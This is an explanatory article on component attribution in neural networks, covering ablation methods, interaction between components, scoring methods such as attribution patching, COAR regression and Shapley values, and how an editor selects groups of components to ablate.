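# Choosing and editing groups of neural network components by attribution scores

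## Components, ablation and what an attribution score claims

Component attribution is a family of methods for estimating how much each internal part of a trained neural network contributes to something the network does, such as labelling a photograph or choosing the next word of a sentence. Researchers use the resulting attribution scores to understand networks and to edit them. To edit a network, they select a group of high-scoring parts and switch them off or alter their weights, aiming to change one behaviour while leaving the rest as it was. A score usually describes a single part, and the effect of changing a group together can be larger or smaller than the sum of its members' separate effects.

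### The parts

A neural network turns an input into an output through a sequence of layers, each of which does arithmetic on the numbers that earlier layers produced. Those numbers are called activations. The layers multiply them by weights, which are numbers fixed by training. A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result, often one that turns every negative value into zero. In convolutional networks, which process images, the usual unit of study is the filter, a small grid of weights that slides across the image or the previous layer's output and gives a large value wherever a certain pattern, such as a curve, appears.

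Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and holds a list of numbers for each one. Its attention layers move information between tokens. Between these layers are multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), blocks of ordinary neurons that process each token separately. Each attention layer has several attention heads. A head computes a weight for every earlier token, then copies over a transformed mixture of their information according to those weights. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how these pieces fit together. The heads in a layer run in parallel, and each adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream. At any depth, the stream equals the token's initial representation plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Every later layer uses that sum as input,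 and a last matrix converts the final sum into a score for each possible next token.

The heads' effects on the answer don't necessarily add up, even though the stream is a sum, because later layers apply nonlinear functions to it. The effect of one head's output on the answer can therefore depend on what the other heads have added to the stream.

A component is any part of a network that the analyst chooses to treat as one unit. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) defines component attribution as giving each component a score for a given output, where components can range from single neurons to entire layers. The choice of component determines how many components need scores. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI language model used in much of this research, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, or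 144 in total. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Mądry, 2024) counts 2,306 filters in a small image classifier (ResNet-18) and 22,720 in a larger one (ResNet-50). For a vision transformer, it treats each row of a weight matrix as a component, which gives 82,944 components.

### The margin

Logits are the raw scores a network assigns to the possible answers before converting them into probabilities. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a single logit is hard to interpret. Researchers mostly track the margin, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one. Shah and colleagues use the wrong answer with the highest logit, so the margin is positive when the prediction is correct and negative when it is wrong. In language tasks, the experimenter often chooses the wrong answer in advance.

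A standard example is the indirect object identification (IOI) task, in which a model has to complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues introduced the task in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) and found that GPT-2 small gives the right name a logit 3.56 higher than the other name's, on average. In a single sentence, a difference of that size would make "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

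### Ablation

To see what a component contributes, researchers ablate it, which means switching it off, and measure how the margin changes. Later layers still need a value in place of the component's output, so the experimenter has to supply one. Zero ablation sets the component's weights or its output to zero. Mean ablation inserts the component's average output over a set of reference inputs. Resample ablation, a form of activation patching, inserts the value that the same component produces on another input. For example, the experimenter runs the model on a sentence about Alice and Bob, saves the output of one head, and pastes it into the run on Mary and John.

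These operations delete different information. Zeroing removes everything a component produces, including any constant part. Wang and colleagues point out that zero is an arbitrary value and that later parts of the network may depend on the component's average output; in practice, they found the results of zeroing noisy. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across the reference inputs. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with the same grammatical template but three unrelated names, which removed the identity of the name a head was passing on while preserving the fact that it was passing on a name. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend similar care when patching from a single input. Pasting activations from "The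 Louvre is in" into a run on "The Colosseum is in" disrupts the processing of the landmark but not whatever detects that the text is English.

The choice of ablation method can change the result considerably. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) compares patching from another input with zeroing for the same sets of components. On a Mary/John sentence, patching achieved a recovery score of 1.000, and the effects of patching and zeroing differed by 0.678. Across all five test sentences, the difference ranged from 0.224 to 0.852.

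### Why ablating is not removing

An ablated network keeps the weights it learned with the component present, whereas a network trained without the component would have learned different ones. Ablation replaces the component's value with an inserted one, and that value may never have occurred in training alongside the network's other values. Zero is a clear example. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) describes how zeroing even an irrelevant component can push later, relevant ones outside their normal range, because all of them share the residual stream.

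Replacing activations with their averages can also put the network in a state that no input produces. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) relays an example in which the activations of two neurons always lie on a circle, so their mean is the centre of the circle. Using only values from real inputs does not by itself solve the problem. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) considers two activations that naturally fill a disc of radius r. Taking the first activation from an input at (r, 0) and the second from an input at (0, r) gives the patched state (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre and so outside the disc. Such a shift does not harm conclusions about the output if later layers ignore its direction, but it misleads when it activates pathways that natural inputs leave inactive.

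Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, tried to separate two sources of ablation damage: deletion, the loss of information about the input, and what they call spoofing, where the inserted value gives the rest of the network wrong information. Their method searches for the constant that does the least damage when it replaces a component's output. Any constant deletes all the information about the particular input, so damage beyond this minimum must come from spoofing. On the IOI task, for the median component, the best constant did 11.1% of the damage done by zeroing the output, 33.0% of the damage done by replacing it with its mean, and 17.7% of the damage done by replacing it with its value on another random input. By this measure, almost nine tenths of the damage from zeroing a typical component comes from spoofing.

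A random real value did worse than the mean, which seems to conflict with Heimersheim and Nanda's view that patching from another input tends to disturb the model less than zeroing or averaging does. The difference lies in how one picks the other input. When Li and Janson used a matched sentence with only the names changed, the best constant did 88.9% as much damage as the patch, so there was little excess damage left to explain. However, a matched sentence may leak some information about the original.

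An attribution score depends on the kind of ablation used. Shah and colleagues ablate components by zeroing. They acknowledge that this shifts activations away from their normal range, and they aim to predict the change in output that the shift causes.

### Groups and additivity

Fix an example and a kind of ablation, and write f(S) for the network's output, here the margin, after ablation of every component in the set S. With nothing ablated the output is f(∅). The damage done by ablating S is

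D(S) = f(∅) − f(S).

Damage can be negative, since some components push against the right answer and the margin rises without them. For a single component A, D(A) is the single effect, also called the leave-one-out score. The summed effect of a group is the total of its members' single effects. The joint effect is D of the whole group, measured by ablating all of it in one run. A group is additive if the two are equal. For a pair, the interaction term is the difference between them:

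I(A, B) = D(A, B) − D(A) − D(B).

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definition. One can also read the term as the change in B's effect once A is ablated, because D(A, B) − D(A) is the damage from ablating B in a network that already lacks A.

Two toy examples show what the term measures. In the first, either of two components, A and B, is enough to produce the behaviour. Mueller illustrates this with two children who throw rocks at the same bottle at the same moment. If one rock is taken away, the bottle still breaks. Likewise, ablating either component alone does no damage, but ablating both destroys the behaviour. In the second example, both components are needed, as when a later head can only work on what an earlier head supplies. Ablating either one destroys the behaviour, so ablating both does no further damage.

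| Pair | D(A) | D(B) | Summed effect | Joint effect | I(A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either suffices | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Both are needed | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 |

Heimersheim and Nanda describe these as OR gates and AND gates. Pure cases are probably uncommon. Mueller expects that when several components contribute to the same output, each will often have a measurable effect on its own. Intermediate cases occur in real models. On the IOI task, Gong and colleagues ablated the three heads of GPT-2 small that mainly copy the right name to the output, and the margin fell by only 0.28 from 2.57. When they also ablated eight backup heads, which have little effect until the first three are ablated, the joint effect was 1.9 times the sum of the separate effects.

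Testing pairs of components cannot reveal interactions among three or more. If any one of three components suffices, ablating one or two of them does no damage, so every single effect and every pairwise term is zero. Ablating all three does damage of 1, which comes entirely from a third-order term. In general, a group's joint effect equals the sum of its members' single effects plus one interaction term for every subset of two or more members. The circuit that Wang and colleagues identified for the IOI task has 26 heads, which makes 325 pairs and about 67 million subsets of all sizes. Positive and negative terms can cancel, so a group may be additive as a whole even if its members interact strongly.

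### The sign convention

Many papers measure the value of keeping components rather than the damage from removing them, which reverses the sign of every pairwise interaction without changing its size. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), for instance, defines its function on the set of attention heads kept, and records the model's accuracy with the other heads in the chosen layers zeroed. Under this convention, each member of the either-suffices pair is worth 1 on its own and the two together are also worth 1, so their interaction is 1 − 2 = −1, where the damage convention gives +1.

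Everyday words such as "redundant" then become unreliable. Butler and colleagues call an interaction between training examples redundant when their combined influence is less than the sum of their individual influences, which fits the either-suffices pair. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026), a study of medical language models, also uses "redundancy" for a joint effect below the sum, but it measures damage from ablation, so the word fits the both-needed pair. In one model, the joint effect of ablating attention heads and selected parts of the MLPs was 24% below the summed effect, though this is a single, unreplicated measurement. The signs can differ even within one paper. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) defines one interaction term between a head and the rest of the network, which follows the presence pattern, and another between ablated components,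 which follows the damage pattern. A backup head in GPT-2 small scores −0.07 on the first and, when paired with the main name-copying heads, +0.26 on the second.

From here on, a group is "more than additive" if ablating it does more damage than its summed effect, and "less than additive" if ablating it does less. The either-suffices pair is more than additive, and the both-needed pair is less than additive.

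### Two uses of a score

People use attribution scores in two ways. One is to rank components when deciding which to examine or put in a group, and only the order of the scores matters for this. The other is to predict the effect of ablating a group, which is a stronger claim because it also depends on the sizes of the scores. Shah and colleagues build this prediction into their definition. They assign each component a score w and approximate the output after an ablation as a constant plus the sum of the scores of the components left in place. The predicted drop in the output from ablating a group is therefore the sum of its members' scores.

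A score can rank components correctly but mispredict a group's effect, or the reverse. Leave-one-out scores correctly put both members of the both-needed pair at the top of the list, but predict twice the true damage for the pair. If two components of an additive pair have true effects of 1.0 and 1.1 and the scores swap them, the ranking is wrong but the prediction for the pair, 2.1, is exact. Leave-one-out scores fail at both for the either-suffices pair, because each member gets zero, the same score as a component that does nothing. Gong and colleagues proved that this defect can extend to any score computed from a component's own activation, gradient and single ablation with all the others in place, because a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component can look identical on those measurements.

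An editor uses attribution scores both to rank components and to predict the effect of ablating them. The ranking is used to choose the group. The scores are also supposed to predict, before anyone runs the ablation, how much the behaviour will change on the target examples, where it should change, and on the reference examples, where it should not. Shah and colleagues note that it is not obvious in advance that a sum of fixed scores should predict this well for a modern network.

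## Scoring the components

Before choosing a group, an editor needs a score for every component. Zhang and colleagues sort scoring methods into three types. The first changes a component and measures the result, the second uses gradients to estimate the result without making the change, and the third fits a linear model to the results of many changes.

The methods disagree sharply about components that back each other up, so it helps to follow one small case through all of them. Take the either-suffices pair and write its output as

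f = a + b − ab,

where a is 1 when component A is intact and 0 when it is ablated, and b does the same for B. As before, each true single effect is 0 and the true joint effect is 1. The formula also gives values for partial ablation, such as a = 0.5, which the gradient methods need.

### Ablating one component at a time

The leave-one-out score is the single effect itself, so A and B both score 0. Each score takes one forward pass, a run of the network from input to output. Scoring the 22,720 filters of a ResNet-50 on one photograph therefore takes 22,721 passes, including one for the intact network. Language models can have far more units to score, because researchers often treat a neuron at each token position as a separate unit. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in AtP*, count 2.7 billion such units for Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

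The scores can also be uninformative. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models*, asked models to name the main object in a picture and blocked one attention head at a time from reading the picture. In 80% of cases with LLaVA-1.5-7B, no head accounted for more than 5% of the logit difference. Kim and colleagues suspect that other heads compensate for the blocked one. Small individual effects don't prove this, because they would also appear if a few hundred heads each contributed a little. There is stronger evidence in the rankings, since restoring 80% of the normal output took more heads when they were ranked by leave-one-out scores than when they were ranked by ablating many heads together.

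### Gradient times change

The gradient of the output with respect to an activation is the rate at which the output changes when that activation changes slightly. One backward pass, the computation that training also uses, gives this rate for every activation in the network at once. Multiplying the rate by the change that an ablation would make gives an estimate of the damage. If h is a component's activation and h′ is the value that the ablation inserts, then

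estimated damage = (h − h′) · ∂f/∂h,

where ∂f/∂h is the gradient in the intact network. When h is a list of numbers, the dot stands for multiplying entry by entry and adding up.

Neel Nanda described this method for language models in 2022 and called it attribution patching. Researchers had already used similar formulas to prune networks. Attribution patching takes two forward passes, one on each input, and one backward pass to score all the components. Shah and colleagues use a version for weights, which multiplies the gradient by the change in the component's parameters.

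For the pair, ∂f/∂a = 1 − b, which is 0 when B is intact. Both components score 0, which matches their true single effects, as measured by leave-one-out. In real networks, the gradient estimate is often wrong even about single effects, because it extends a straight line from one point of a curved function.

Kramár and colleagues studied these errors in Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They found two ways an important component can get a score near zero. The first is saturation. An attention head computes its weights by comparing a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token. If nearly all the weight already falls on one token, a slight change to the query or key has almost no effect, so the gradient is close to zero. Replacing the query may still move the head's attention to a different token. Their correction recomputes the attention weights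 exactly with the replaced query or key, and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two additional forward passes.

The second failure is cancellation. A component can raise the output directly and lower it by a similar amount through later layers. A small relative error in either estimate can then exceed the difference between them, leaving a score far below the true effect. GradDrop reduces this problem by repeating the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averaging the absolute values of the resulting estimates. Attribution patching with both corrections is called AtP\*.

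AtP\* averages absolute values, so it discards the sign of an effect. Kramár and colleagues use it to shortlist components, then ablate those components to measure their actual effects. They evaluate how well AtP\* ranks components but offer no evidence on how closely its scores match the true effect sizes. AtP\* is therefore adequate for ranking components but not for predicting a group's effect.

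Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, try to correct the sizes of the scores. The error of the straight-line estimate is ½ δᵀHδ plus a smaller remainder, where δ is the change in the activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output, which describes how the gradient changes. Computing the first term takes one extra backward pass and does not require all of H. They also show that the curvature has to come from the whole network. Across three model families, the network's curvature was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's own activation function and almost uncorrelated with it (r = 0.04). Correcting with the neuron's own curvature gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

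For large changes, the method splits δ into K equal steps and applies the correction at each one, so the bound on the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/K². With five steps, it cut the error on Llama-3.1-8B by up to 82%.

Even a perfect correction of this kind leaves the pair's scores at 0, because the second derivative of f with respect to a alone is zero. All the joint damage comes from the mixed derivative ∂²f/∂a∂b = −1. When a and b both fall by 1, this term changes the output by (−1) · (−1) · (−1) = −1. Zhang and Wang acknowledge that ablating components jointly adds such mixed terms, but they leave the terms out because computing them all would take a number of passes proportional to the square of the number of components.

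### Integrated gradients

A gradient in the intact network can be close to zero even though the output changes a great deal further along. *Beyond Patching* (2026) gives this as the reason for integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient over a path instead of using a single point. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced it in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) to score the inputs of a network, such as pixels. The path is the straight line from a baseline x′, for example a black image, to the actual input x. The score of input i is

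(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ dt, with the gradient at the point x′ + t(x − x′).

The scores of all the inputs add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, a sum over m points replaces the integral, and each point takes a forward and a backward pass.

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, extended integrated gradients to units inside the network. Their score, conductance, measures how much of the inputs' attribution flows through a given unit. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, proved that conductance is the same as integrated gradients computed on a hidden layer, which made it much easier to compute. Completeness applies to a set of units through which all the information must pass, such as a whole layer in a simple network. Adding up scores from successive layers counts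 the same change in the output several times.

For the pair, the result depends on which components move along the path. If both go from ablated to intact together, then a = b = t, the gradient ∂f/∂a is 1 − t, and A's score is

∫₀¹ (1 − t) dt = 1/2.

By symmetry B also scores 1/2, and the two scores add up to the true joint damage of 1. If A moves while B stays intact, ∂f/∂a = 1 − b is 0 at every point, so A's score is 0. In general, integrated gradients along a path that moves only one component reproduce that component's leave-one-out score, because integrating a rate of change gives the total change.

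*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate behaviours inside language models, defines a version for each kind of path. One interpolates a layer's activations and repeats this for each layer, and the other interpolates the model's input once. In the layer-by-layer version, two independent backups would share the credit if they were in the same layer, but both would score 0 if they were in different layers, because each stays intact while the other is interpolated.

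### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, starts with the output and divides it among the components, working backwards one layer at a time. Suppose unit j adds up contributions hᵢwᵢⱼ from the units in the layer below, with total zⱼ. In its basic form, LRP gives each of those units a share of j's relevance in proportion to its contribution:

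Rᵢ = Σⱼ (hᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ.

The shares for each j add up to one, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer unless a constant term absorbs some of it. Computing a full set of scores requires one forward pass and one modified backward pass. Attention needs extra rules because it multiplies activations by each other instead of by fixed weights. AttnLRP is a set of such rules for transformers. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes relevance patching (RelP) as using the attribution-patching formula with an LRP signal in place of the gradient.

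For the pair, the result depends on how the network computes f. Suppose it computes a, b and −ab separately and adds them, and the rule for products splits relevance equally between the two factors. With both components intact, the three terms are 1, 1 and −1. A receives 1 from the first term and −1/2 from the product, for a total of 1/2, and B receives the same total.

Now suppose another network computes the same function in the form 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). With both components intact, the product is 0 and the constant 1 accounts for the whole output, so A and B both receive a score of 0. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* argues that a good score should be the same for any two networks that compute the same function. Gradients and integrated gradients meet this requirement, but LRP in general does not.

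### Regression on random ablations

All the scores so far are computed from one component at a time or from gradients. Shah and colleagues introduced COAR (component attribution via regression) in 2024. For a given example, COAR ablates large random groups of components, then works out the individual scores from the results.

1. Draw a random set of components of a fixed size, ablate all of them, and record the margin. Repeat this m times.
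2. Find the constant c and the scores w that best predict the recorded margins, by minimising the total of (c + the sum of w over the components left in place − the recorded margin)².

Step 2 is ordinary linear regression. Its data are the m ablations, and its variables record which components were present. The method needs no gradients, only forward passes, one per ablation for each example. Shah and colleagues used these settings:

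| Network | Components | Share ablated each time | Ablations | Ablations per component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 2,306 | 10% | 50,000 | 22 |
| ResNet-50 | 22,720 | 5% | 100,000 | 4.4 |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/16) | 82,944 | 5% | 200,000 | 2.4 |
| GPT-2 | 64,512 | 2.5% | 200,000 | 3.1 |
| Phi-2 | 55,552 | 2.5% | 100,000 | 1.8 |

Leave-one-out takes one ablation per component, so the last column also shows how many times more ablations COAR needs. For the largest networks the increase is modest, because each run gives information about thousands of components. The measurements are noisy, though. Each run on the ResNet-50 turns off 1,136 filters at once, and the regression has to average over many runs to separate their effects. Shah and colleagues report that using half or even a fifth as many ablations makes the scores only slightly less predictive. They also found that COAR's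 scores predict the results of new random ablations better than leave-one-out, gradient or conductance scores do.

To apply the regression to the pair, ablate each component independently with probability p. With independent ablations and unlimited data, A's score is the average output with A intact minus the average output with A ablated. With A intact, the output is always 1. With A ablated, it is 1 only if B is intact, which has probability 1 − p. So

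w(A) = 1 − (1 − p) = p,

and B also scores p. The fitted line has to match the overall average output, which is 1 − p² because the output fails only when both components are off. Each component is present with probability 1 − p, so

c + 2p(1 − p) = 1 − p², which gives c = (1 − p)².

With both components ablated, no scores remain to add and the predicted output is just c. Measured from the true intact output of 1, the predicted joint damage is

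1 − (1 − p)² = 2p − p².

This is 0.19 at p = 0.1 and 0.75 at p = 0.5, but the true damage is 1. At p = 0.05, the share COAR used for the ResNet-50, it is just under 0.1.

Adding the two scores without the constant gives 2p, which is slightly larger. The difference arises because the line predicts c + 2p = 1 + p² for the intact pair, which is higher than the true output. At p = 0.5, the scores sum to exactly 1 only because the line overstates the intact output as 1.25.

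Kramár and colleagues derived the same dependence on p for a network of any size. They studied a simpler estimator, the average effect of random sets that include a component minus the average effect of sets that do not. If components interact only in pairs, the expected score of A is

D(A) + p · (the sum of I(A, B) over all other components B).

A component with a single backup gains very little from this at a small p, but one that has small interactions of the same sign with thousands of others may gain a lot.

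### The Shapley value

The Shapley value comes from the theory of cooperative games, where it divides a group's reward among the players. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, applied it to the filters of image classifiers. Imagine ablating all the components in a random order until none is left. Each component receives the extra damage that occurs when its turn comes, and its Shapley value is the average of this extra damage over all possible orders. For n components this equals

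φ(A) = (1/n) · Σ [D(T ∪ {A}) − D(T)] / C(n − 1, |T|),

where the sum covers every set T of other components and C(n − 1, |T|) is the number of sets of the same size as T.

A and B can be ablated in only two orders. Ablating A first does no damage. Ablating A second, when B is already off, does damage of 1. A's score is the average, 1/2, and B's score is the same.

Ghorbani and Zou justify the formula by the conditions it satisfies. A component that doesn't change the performance of any partial network gets a score of zero. Two interchangeable components get equal scores. If the performance measure is the sum of two measures, each component's score is the sum of its scores under those two measures. The scores of all components add up to the whole network's performance. No other way of dividing the performance meets all these conditions.

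Calculating the values exactly would require evaluating every subset of the components, which is infeasible for the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, the larger of the two networks in the study. The algorithm instead uses three techniques to estimate them.

- **Permutations.** The algorithm draws a random order, ablates the filters one by one in that order, and records the drop in performance at each step. Averaging over many orders gives an unbiased estimate. Ablating a filter here means fixing its output at its average over validation images.
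- **Truncation.** Performance collapses long before the last filter is off. Once it falls below a threshold, the algorithm records zero for all the remaining filters in that order and moves on. This reduces the work by close to a factor of ten.
- **Bandit sampling.** Most filters have values near zero, and the aim is to find the top 100, so precise values for the rest are unnecessary. The algorithm keeps a confidence interval for each filter and continues sampling only those whose interval contains the current 100th-largest value. It stops when no such filter remains.

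The last technique is named after the multi-armed bandit, the problem of deciding which slot machine to try next. In SqueezeNet, a smaller network with 2,976 filters, plain permutation sampling needed about 100,000 samples, while the bandit version needed fewer than 10,000 for most filters. The two sets of values had a rank correlation of 0.988.

Truncation also affects which partial networks contribute to a score. A Shapley value gives equal weight to every stage, from the full network down to the last remaining filter, but in practice nearly all the measured damage comes from early in each removal order, while the network still works.

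### How the background changes a score

The scores for the pair range from 0 to 1/2 because they measure different things, and all of them are calculated correctly. Let the background, T, be the set of other components that are already off. Ablating A against that background adds damage equal to D(T ∪ {A}) − D(T). For the pair, this is 0 if B is intact and 1 if B is off.

Leave-one-out measures the added damage when all other components are on, and the gradient estimates the same quantity. The regression score, at least when components interact only in pairs, is the average added damage when each other component is off with probability p. The Shapley value is the average of this quantity over p from 0 to 1. This follows because the probability that exactly a given set of k of the other n − 1 components is off is pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹⁻ᵏ, and integrating this from 0 to 1 gives 1/(n · C(n − 1, k)), the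 weight in the Shapley formula. For the pair, the regression score is p, so the Shapley value is the average of p from 0 to 1, which is 1/2.

Averaged scores such as the Shapley value are not better in every respect. Comparing the pair with its opposite, the both-needed pair f = ab, shows what they miss. The true joint damage is 1 in both cases.

| Score | Either suffices: each | Predicted joint damage | Both needed: each | Predicted joint damage |
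|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Gradient times change | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Regression, p = 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.9 | 1.81 |
| Regression, p = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Integrated gradients, joint path | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

Integrated gradients and the Shapley value correctly predict the damage from ablating both components in a pair, but they give every component in the table a score of 1/2. Ablating just one component does no damage in the first pair and destroys the behaviour in the second. Leave-one-out predicts these single ablations correctly but is wrong about the joint ablation in both pairs.

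The joint predictions are also correct only because the pair is the whole network. Suppose a network has three components, any one of which is enough to produce the full output. Each component's Shapley value is then 1/3, as is its joint-path integrated gradient, since ∫₀¹ (1 − t)² dt = 1/3. The predicted damage from ablating two of them is 2/3, but the true damage is 0. The scores sum to the true damage for the complete set, but this doesn't guarantee a correct sum for the smaller groups that an editor ablates.

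A reasonable response is to score components against a background similar to the planned edit. Shah and colleagues found some evidence for this in the ResNet-50, where scores fitted with 5% of the filters ablated better predicted the effects of small random ablations, and scores fitted with 10% ablated better predicted the effects of large ones.

Matching the size of the group is not enough, because an edit ablates a chosen group rather than a random one. When each component is ablated independently with probability p = 0.05, a given pair is ablated together in about one run in 400, but an editor who ranks components by their role in one behaviour may well pick both.

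### Scoring methods in recent work

Neuron Shapley and COAR were starting points, but most recent work on language models uses scores that take less compute. Gradient methods are the usual choice, often in the form of edge attribution patching (EAP), which scores the connections between components instead of the components themselves. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) describes both the component and edge versions, each with a variant that uses integrated gradients. *Beyond Patching* also describes a variant that replaces the margin with a measure of change in the whole next-token distribution, so the experimenter does not have to pick a wrong answer in advance. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* uses the integrated-gradients version of EAP together with relevance patching.

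Integrated gradients can still require too much compute. Zhang and Wang estimate that using it to approximate single-component patching takes about 25 days of GPU time per task for models with 8 billion parameters or more.

Kim and colleagues later applied COAR's regression to the attention heads of ten vision-language models. Ranking heads by regression score reached 80% of the normal output with fewer heads than ranking them by leave-one-out score or by attention to the image.

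A newer approach, *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), learns one score per component by training. Each training step draws a budget k at random, keeps roughly the k components with the highest scores, and replaces the others with their values from another input. Because the replacement is partial, gradients can reach the scores, and training adjusts them so that the kept components preserve the behaviour at every budget. Arora and colleagues prove that a single plain gradient step gives, on average, a form of integrated gradients. Further training moves the scores away from that result.

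Arora and colleagues' method leads the public ranking of *MIB* with a score of 5.6, against 1.95 for the next entry. The benchmark keeps the top-ranked components at a range of sizes, replaces the rest, and measures how much of the margin remains. The gap between the two scores is hard to interpret, because the margin can rise well above its value in the intact model and inflate the score. Arora and colleagues point this out and add a second measure, which counts correct answers and gives more weight to small sets of components. On that measure, their method either beats integrated gradients or comes close behind, depending on the kind of component.

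Learned scores of this type only rank the components, since adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. When two components back each other up, as in the either-suffices pair, training tends to push one to the top of the ranking and the other to the bottom. This is because, with a budget of one component, keeping A or B entirely gives an output of 1, while keeping half of each gives 0.75. Such a ranking works well for finding a small set that preserves a behaviour, but deleting the behaviour requires removing both components, and the second may be far down the list.

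Ablation tests show that the choice of score matters a great deal in large models. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) ranked the weight-matrix rows of five language models and zeroed the 30% with the lowest scores. If a ranking is good, removing these rows should do little damage. They measured the damage by perplexity, which is low when a model predicts text well. In Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity was 98 with integrated gradients and 830 with AttnLRP, but about 140,000 when they ranked rows by average activation. Averaging the integrated gradients and AttnLRP rankings lowered perplexity to 66.

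Average activation consistently picked out the wrong rows, even though it did best on a common check of reliability, the correlation between rankings from 8 and from 128 text samples. That correlation was 0.994 for average activation, 0.965 for integrated gradients and 0.913 for AttnLRP.

Simple activation scores can work in some settings. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) ranked the attention heads of the instruction-tuned version of the same model by activation size, then ablated or restored the top-ranked heads step by step and tracked the model's confidence in its answer. Ranking by activation size scored 92.8, compared with 7.8 for a random ranking. The two tests use different kinds of components and measure different things, so a score that works for heads on one task may be useless for weight rows across general text.

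## Choosing the group and its size

After scoring every component, an editor still has to decide which ones to ablate and how many. Ablating those with the highest scores on the target examples is risky because some components matter on almost every input. Researchers therefore usually score the components on both target and reference examples, rank them by some contrast between the two scores, and use fresh examples to decide how many of the top-ranked components to ablate.

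### The aim of an edit

Shah and colleagues state the aim as two conditions. Let D_z(S) be the damage that ablating the group S does to the output on example z. The edit is (ε, δ)-effective if

- the average of |D_z(S)| over reference examples is at most ε, and
- the average of |D_z(S)| over target examples is at least δ.

A good edit has a small ε and a large δ. The averages cover the whole distribution of each kind of example, including inputs the editor has never seen.

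The definition uses absolute values, so rises and falls both count as changes. Suppose an edit raises the margin by 2 on half the reference examples and lowers it by 2 on the other half. The average margin stays the same, but the average absolute change is 2, so the edit fails for any ε below 2. A stable average accuracy or margin on the reference examples is therefore not enough to show that an edit meets the definition. On the target examples, a large change in either direction meets the definition, so the selection rule must specify the direction.

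Testing every group is infeasible. There are about 9.3 trillion ways to choose five attention heads from 1,024, and a ResNet-50 with 22,720 filters has 2²²⁷²⁰ possible groups. Scoring components individually makes the search manageable, provided the effects of the components in a group roughly add up.

If attribution scores added up exactly and all had the same sign, choosing a group would be a knapsack problem. Each component would have a value, its effect on the target examples, and a weight, its effect on the reference examples. The editor would look for the group with the largest total value whose total weight is at most ε. A simple approximate solution is to take components in descending order of value divided by weight.

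### Contrasting target and reference examples

Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, rank neurons by a ratio of this kind. They wanted to remove a language model's ability to write code while preserving its performance on general text. A neuron's score is

importance on code / (importance on general text + a small constant),

where the constant prevents division by zero. Importance is usually the neuron's average absolute activation. That measures how active a neuron is and says nothing directly about the damage from ablating it, so both the benefit and the cost are rough estimates.

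In *Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs*, Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) compute relevance with LRP on general text, such as Wikipedia articles, and on text that shows an undesired behaviour, such as toxic replies. They then use the difference between the two to prune the parts of the network whose relevance is most specific to the undesired text.

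A difference between two averages can be large by chance if the scores vary a lot between examples. COAR-Edit, the editing procedure that Shah and colleagues built on their regression scores, corrects for this by dividing the difference by its estimated standard error:

τ = (μ_T − μ_R) / √(σ_T²/n_T + σ_R²/n_R).

Here μ_T and σ_T² are the mean and variance of the component's scores over the n_T target examples, and μ_R, σ_R² and n_R are the same quantities for the reference examples. τ is the two-sample t statistic, which is used to test whether two groups have the same mean. A positive COAR score means the component supports the right answer. To lower the margin on the target examples, for instance to make a classifier forget a class, the editor ablates the k components with the highest τ. To raise it, for instance to correct a mistake, the editor ablates the k with the lowest τ.

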